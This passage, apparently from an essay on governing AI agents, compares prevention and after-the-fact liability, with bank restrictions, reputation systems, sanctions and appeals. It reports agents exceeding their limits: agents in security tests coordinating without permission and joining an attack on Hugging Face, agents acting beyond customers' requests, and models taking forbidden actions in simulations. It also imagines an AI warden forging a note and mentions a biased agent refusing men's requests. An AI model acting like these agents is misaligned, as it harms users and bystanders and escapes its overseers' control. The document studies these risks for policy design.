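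Corporations provide a precedent because the law shapes how they make decisions, as well as fining them after they break it. American states grant charters only for lawful purposes, and directors who intentionally make a company break the law violate their duties to it. Courts can disqualify directors and, in extreme cases, dissolve the company.

Agents need to obey the law reliably, and current models may not. In Anthropic's replays of its security incidents, explicit prohibitions stopped models more often than vague evidence did, but a reminder became much less effective within a few steps. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require tests before anyone deploys an agent in a high-stakes government role.

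### How fast harm spreads, and whether anyone can repair it

A penalty can come too late to limit the damage. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, reports that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests began coordinating without permission in July 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders, a penalty could affect only what happened next.

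The same problem can arise on a smaller scale. An agent that wrongly sends out 100 a minute will send 48,000 over an eight-hour night. A daily limit of 1,000 would stop it after ten minutes. The limit works equally well on a dishonest agent and one that has misread its instructions, and it doesn't depend on a person noticing the problem.

Speed matters less if someone can reverse the damage, as when a shop refunds an unwanted order. But Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes how fraudsters exploited the fast, irreversible payments on Zelle, a service for sending money from a banking app. Banks, regulators and customers spent years disputing who was responsible.

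Money can't repair some injuries. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The warden, angry at a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue, and the state will probably pay the damages. But if the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may get nothing, because the agent isn't a person who can be sued, the staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. An agent that refused to forge the note would protect the prisoner's eyesight, which damages could not restore.

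Prevention may not be worthwhile when harm is slow, minor and repairable. If a translation agent sometimes delivers work a day late, a lower rating and a partial refund are probably enough. Making every such agent pass an official test could cost more than all the delays.

### Rules for cases nobody foresaw

Some limits, such as a ban on moving money without the customer's approval, are easy to write, but others, such as a duty to take reasonable care, depend on judgment. Even a perfectly obedient agent could do harm that no law forbids. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that acts harmless when people do them may become harmful when AI systems do them much faster or on a much larger scale. A million agents asking a town hall polite questions, for example, could make the office unusable.

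Detailed rules can be very effective when the people writing them know what situations agents will face. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports that models took forbidden actions in 46 of 384 simulated tasks with no rule, 27 with a brief rule and none with a detailed one. But the same person wrote the detailed rule and designed the situations in which the models would need it. A bank or legislature writing rules for next year's agents doesn't have that advantage.

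The main reason to keep consequences that come after the harm is that a deployer who could escape all liability by completing a checklist would have no financial incentive to look for dangers missing from the list. Liability provides that incentive, and regulators can learn from each new case which rule to add. O'Keefe and colleagues present law-following AI as a complement to liability, and they expect law-following agents to break the law occasionally.

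People who favour prevention don't want to rely on liability alone, because misconduct can be hard to detect, its cause hard to prove, and the company responsible too poor to pay. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about how serious these problems are for private companies. Some thought adapted liability rules could provide adequate incentives. Others pointed out that insurers will often pay the claims, so liability improves safety only if insurers can price the risk accurately or get their clients to reduce it. Insurers don't seem to have done this well in cybersecurity. Few participants disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials.

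Too much obedience can also be a problem. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and legislators may have written some rules expecting officials to rarely enforce them. O'Keefe and colleagues think it is more important for agents to follow core criminal and constitutional law than obscure regulations, and they might let agents take some legal risks. An agent's refusals may also be unfair. Workshop participants discussed an agent that learns to associate men with violence and then refuses a request from a man that it would have accepted from a woman. People need to be able to complain about such refusals and get them corrected, which requires an institution that acts after the event.

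### What mistakes cost: the banks' restrictions

In October 2026, several large American banks were blocking or restricting outside AI agents in customer accounts. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, some customers had given agents their usernames and passwords, and some agents had reportedly tried to do things the customers hadn't asked for. No reports confirmed that anyone had lost money. Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents even though it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms.

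IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in but lets approved providers read some account data. The brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, including Meta's assistant Muse. It was also developing connections that would let agents check balances and do research but not move money.

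These measures make sense if transfers are fast and hard to reverse. But they exclude careful agents along with reckless ones, because the banks are blocking all agents without looking at their records. Many banks may have little alternative for now. In a survey by the security vendor Darwinium, reported in American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*, 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% of organisations across industries. Those banks have to either block agents or let them in and risk more fraud.

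A reputation system would offer something in between. Suppose agents try to start 10,000 sessions at a bank. Of these, 9,900 would be useful, each worth 2 to the customer, and the other 100 would be harmful, each causing a loss of 500. Suppose also that by checking agents' records, the bank could turn away 80% of the harmful sessions but would also turn away 5% of the useful ones.

| Policy | Useful work lost | Harm done | Total cost |
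|---|---|---|---|
| Admit every agent | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Block every agent | 19,800 | 0 | 19,800 |
| Admit agents by record | 990 | 10,000 | 10,990 |

Relying on the record is the best policy here only because the losses are moderate. It still lets 20 harmful sessions through, so if each one cost more than about 940, blocking every agent would be cheaper. A bank could therefore use records to decide which agents may make small payments, and block all agents from making large transfers. Limiting the size of payments makes the record more useful because it limits how much the bank loses from each mistake.

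The bank would first have to know which agent it was dealing with. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* notes that an agent using a customer's login is hard to distinguish from the customer. Honest deployers have no reason to identify their agents under a total ban, but they would if joining a register gave their agents better access. New agents could start with permission only to read account data, although months of reading balances correctly would be weak evidence of how an agent handles payments.

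Some companies already sell or use narrower controls. The fraud-detection vendor BioCatch assesses whether each agent is malicious and asks the customer to confirm that they authorised it, according to American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming*. This consent is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the agent will do what the customer wants. The trading company Robinhood gives agents separate funds, spending limits and an emergency stop but leaves the risk with the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

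Prevention doesn't settle who pays for the losses it fails to stop. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America is working out who would be liable for payments an AI authorises, and wants a human to approve any money leaving an account.

### What a sanction needs besides a penalty

In the example, the bank turns away 575 sessions because of the agents' records, and 495 of those sessions would have been harmless. When misconduct is rare, even a fairly accurate system will mostly penalise the innocent. A sanctioning scheme therefore needs ways to limit and correct its mistakes.

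In a position paper presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually well-behaved agents can still produce harmful results as a group, but they don't conclude that agents simply need more punishment. The paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, distinguishes the sanction itself from whatever makes it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and warns that punishments can cascade and repair can fail.

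If a bank suspends a budgeting agent for moving 300 out of the wrong account, the deployer needs to have known beforehand that the account was off limits, and to learn afterwards which transfer led to the suspension. Neither the deployer nor the agent can work out what to change from a bare notice that access has ended. The bank also needs proof that the agent, not the customer, made the transfer, which is difficult to get if both used the same password.

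A short suspension might be proportionate to a mistake of 300, but a ban on every agent that runs on the same model would affect thousands of customers who had nothing to do with it. When the evidence is weak, the bank has reason to choose a sanction it can reverse, such as a suspension, over one that may be permanent, such as deleting the agent's memory.

Repair should return the 300 to the customer and let the deployer fix the fault and regain access. The program in the Cournot market gave firms a similar way back through sustained good conduct. Without a way to regain access, a deployer has more to gain from returning under another name than from repairing the agent. One sanction can also trigger others. If other banks automatically copied the suspension, and marketplaces then lowered the agent's rating because so many banks had suspended it, a single error could shut the agent out everywhere.

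The deployer should be able to appeal to someone other than the official or program that imposed the suspension. Törnberg recommends that institutions for AI agents record their decisions and reasons, and allow independent appeals to overturn those decisions. Appeals may repeat the original bias if the people or agents hearing them aren't independent. Authority based on past performance can also become concentrated in a few established evaluators. Törnberg would also make identifiable people or organisations accountable for what the agents do.

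Whoever runs the scheme may also have an interest in the outcome. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes a 2019 dispute involving Cushion, a startup whose chatbot logged in to customers' accounts and disputed bank charges. It had won almost $1 million in refunds. A large bank warned that it might block Cushion and urged the startup to get its data through an intermediary the bank had approved. Cushion's founder feared that this would stop it from contesting fees. Banks had real security concerns about such apps, but a bank that decides which agents are acceptable can also exclude one for costing it money.

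A public regulator would have less of a conflict of interest, though it might take weeks to decide. As a compromise, the bank could suspend an agent at once, and an independent body could review the decision within a few days. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues believe that humans should have a say in the values built into such institutions for as long as humans bear the consequences, even if AI systems eventually run the institutions. In the banking case, that would mean giving customers some influence over the rules, along with banks and AI companies.

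### Using penalties to enforce prevention

Most countries combine prevention and punishment on the roads. Drivers need a licence before they start and are liable for the accidents they cause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest similar combinations for AI agents. The law could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make deployers strictly liable when their agents break it. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how far private companies should need permission in advance, because licensing could slow innovation and restrict personal liberty. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how well the agents do in tests.

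Penalties can also enforce duties to prevent harm. American law can penalise the owner of a building that disabled people can't enter, which gives builders a reason to include a ramp. Regulators could likewise fine deployers who leave out a required safeguard, even if their agents haven't yet hurt anyone.

When a deployer has little money, fining it for leaving out a safeguard can work better than penalising it after an accident, because the fine can be small enough for it to pay. Suppose a safeguard costs 800 a year and would eliminate a 2% annual chance of a serious accident. If victims can trace the deployer only half the time, the deployer faces a 1% chance of paying each year, so the penalty must be at least 80,000 to make the safeguard worth buying. If inspectors instead check one deployer in five each year, a fine of 4,000 for leaving out the safeguard is enough. A student with savings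 of 5,000 could pay that fine but not the 80,000 penalty.

Inspections work only on deployers that inspectors can find, so they would suit banks and software companies much better than someone like MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator. American bank regulators already do some of this work. According to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), they have been questioning banks about their controls on AI, its access to data and the risks from outside vendors.

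The law can also remove the gain from misconduct instead of imposing a penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues propose letting people cancel unfavourable contracts that a henchman induced them to sign. Government agents could refuse to deal with other agents that had not passed tests of whether they obey the law. Neither measure depends on the offending agent fearing anything, although cancelling a contract helps only if the victim finds out what happened.

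Permissions could also depend on an agent's record. A bank might let a new agent only read balances, then allow payments of up to 50, and later up to 500, as its record improved. After a serious mistake, the bank would lower the limit until the deployer had fixed the fault. This would give an agent that wanted to keep making payments a reason to behave well, and the limit would still restrict an agent that didn't care.
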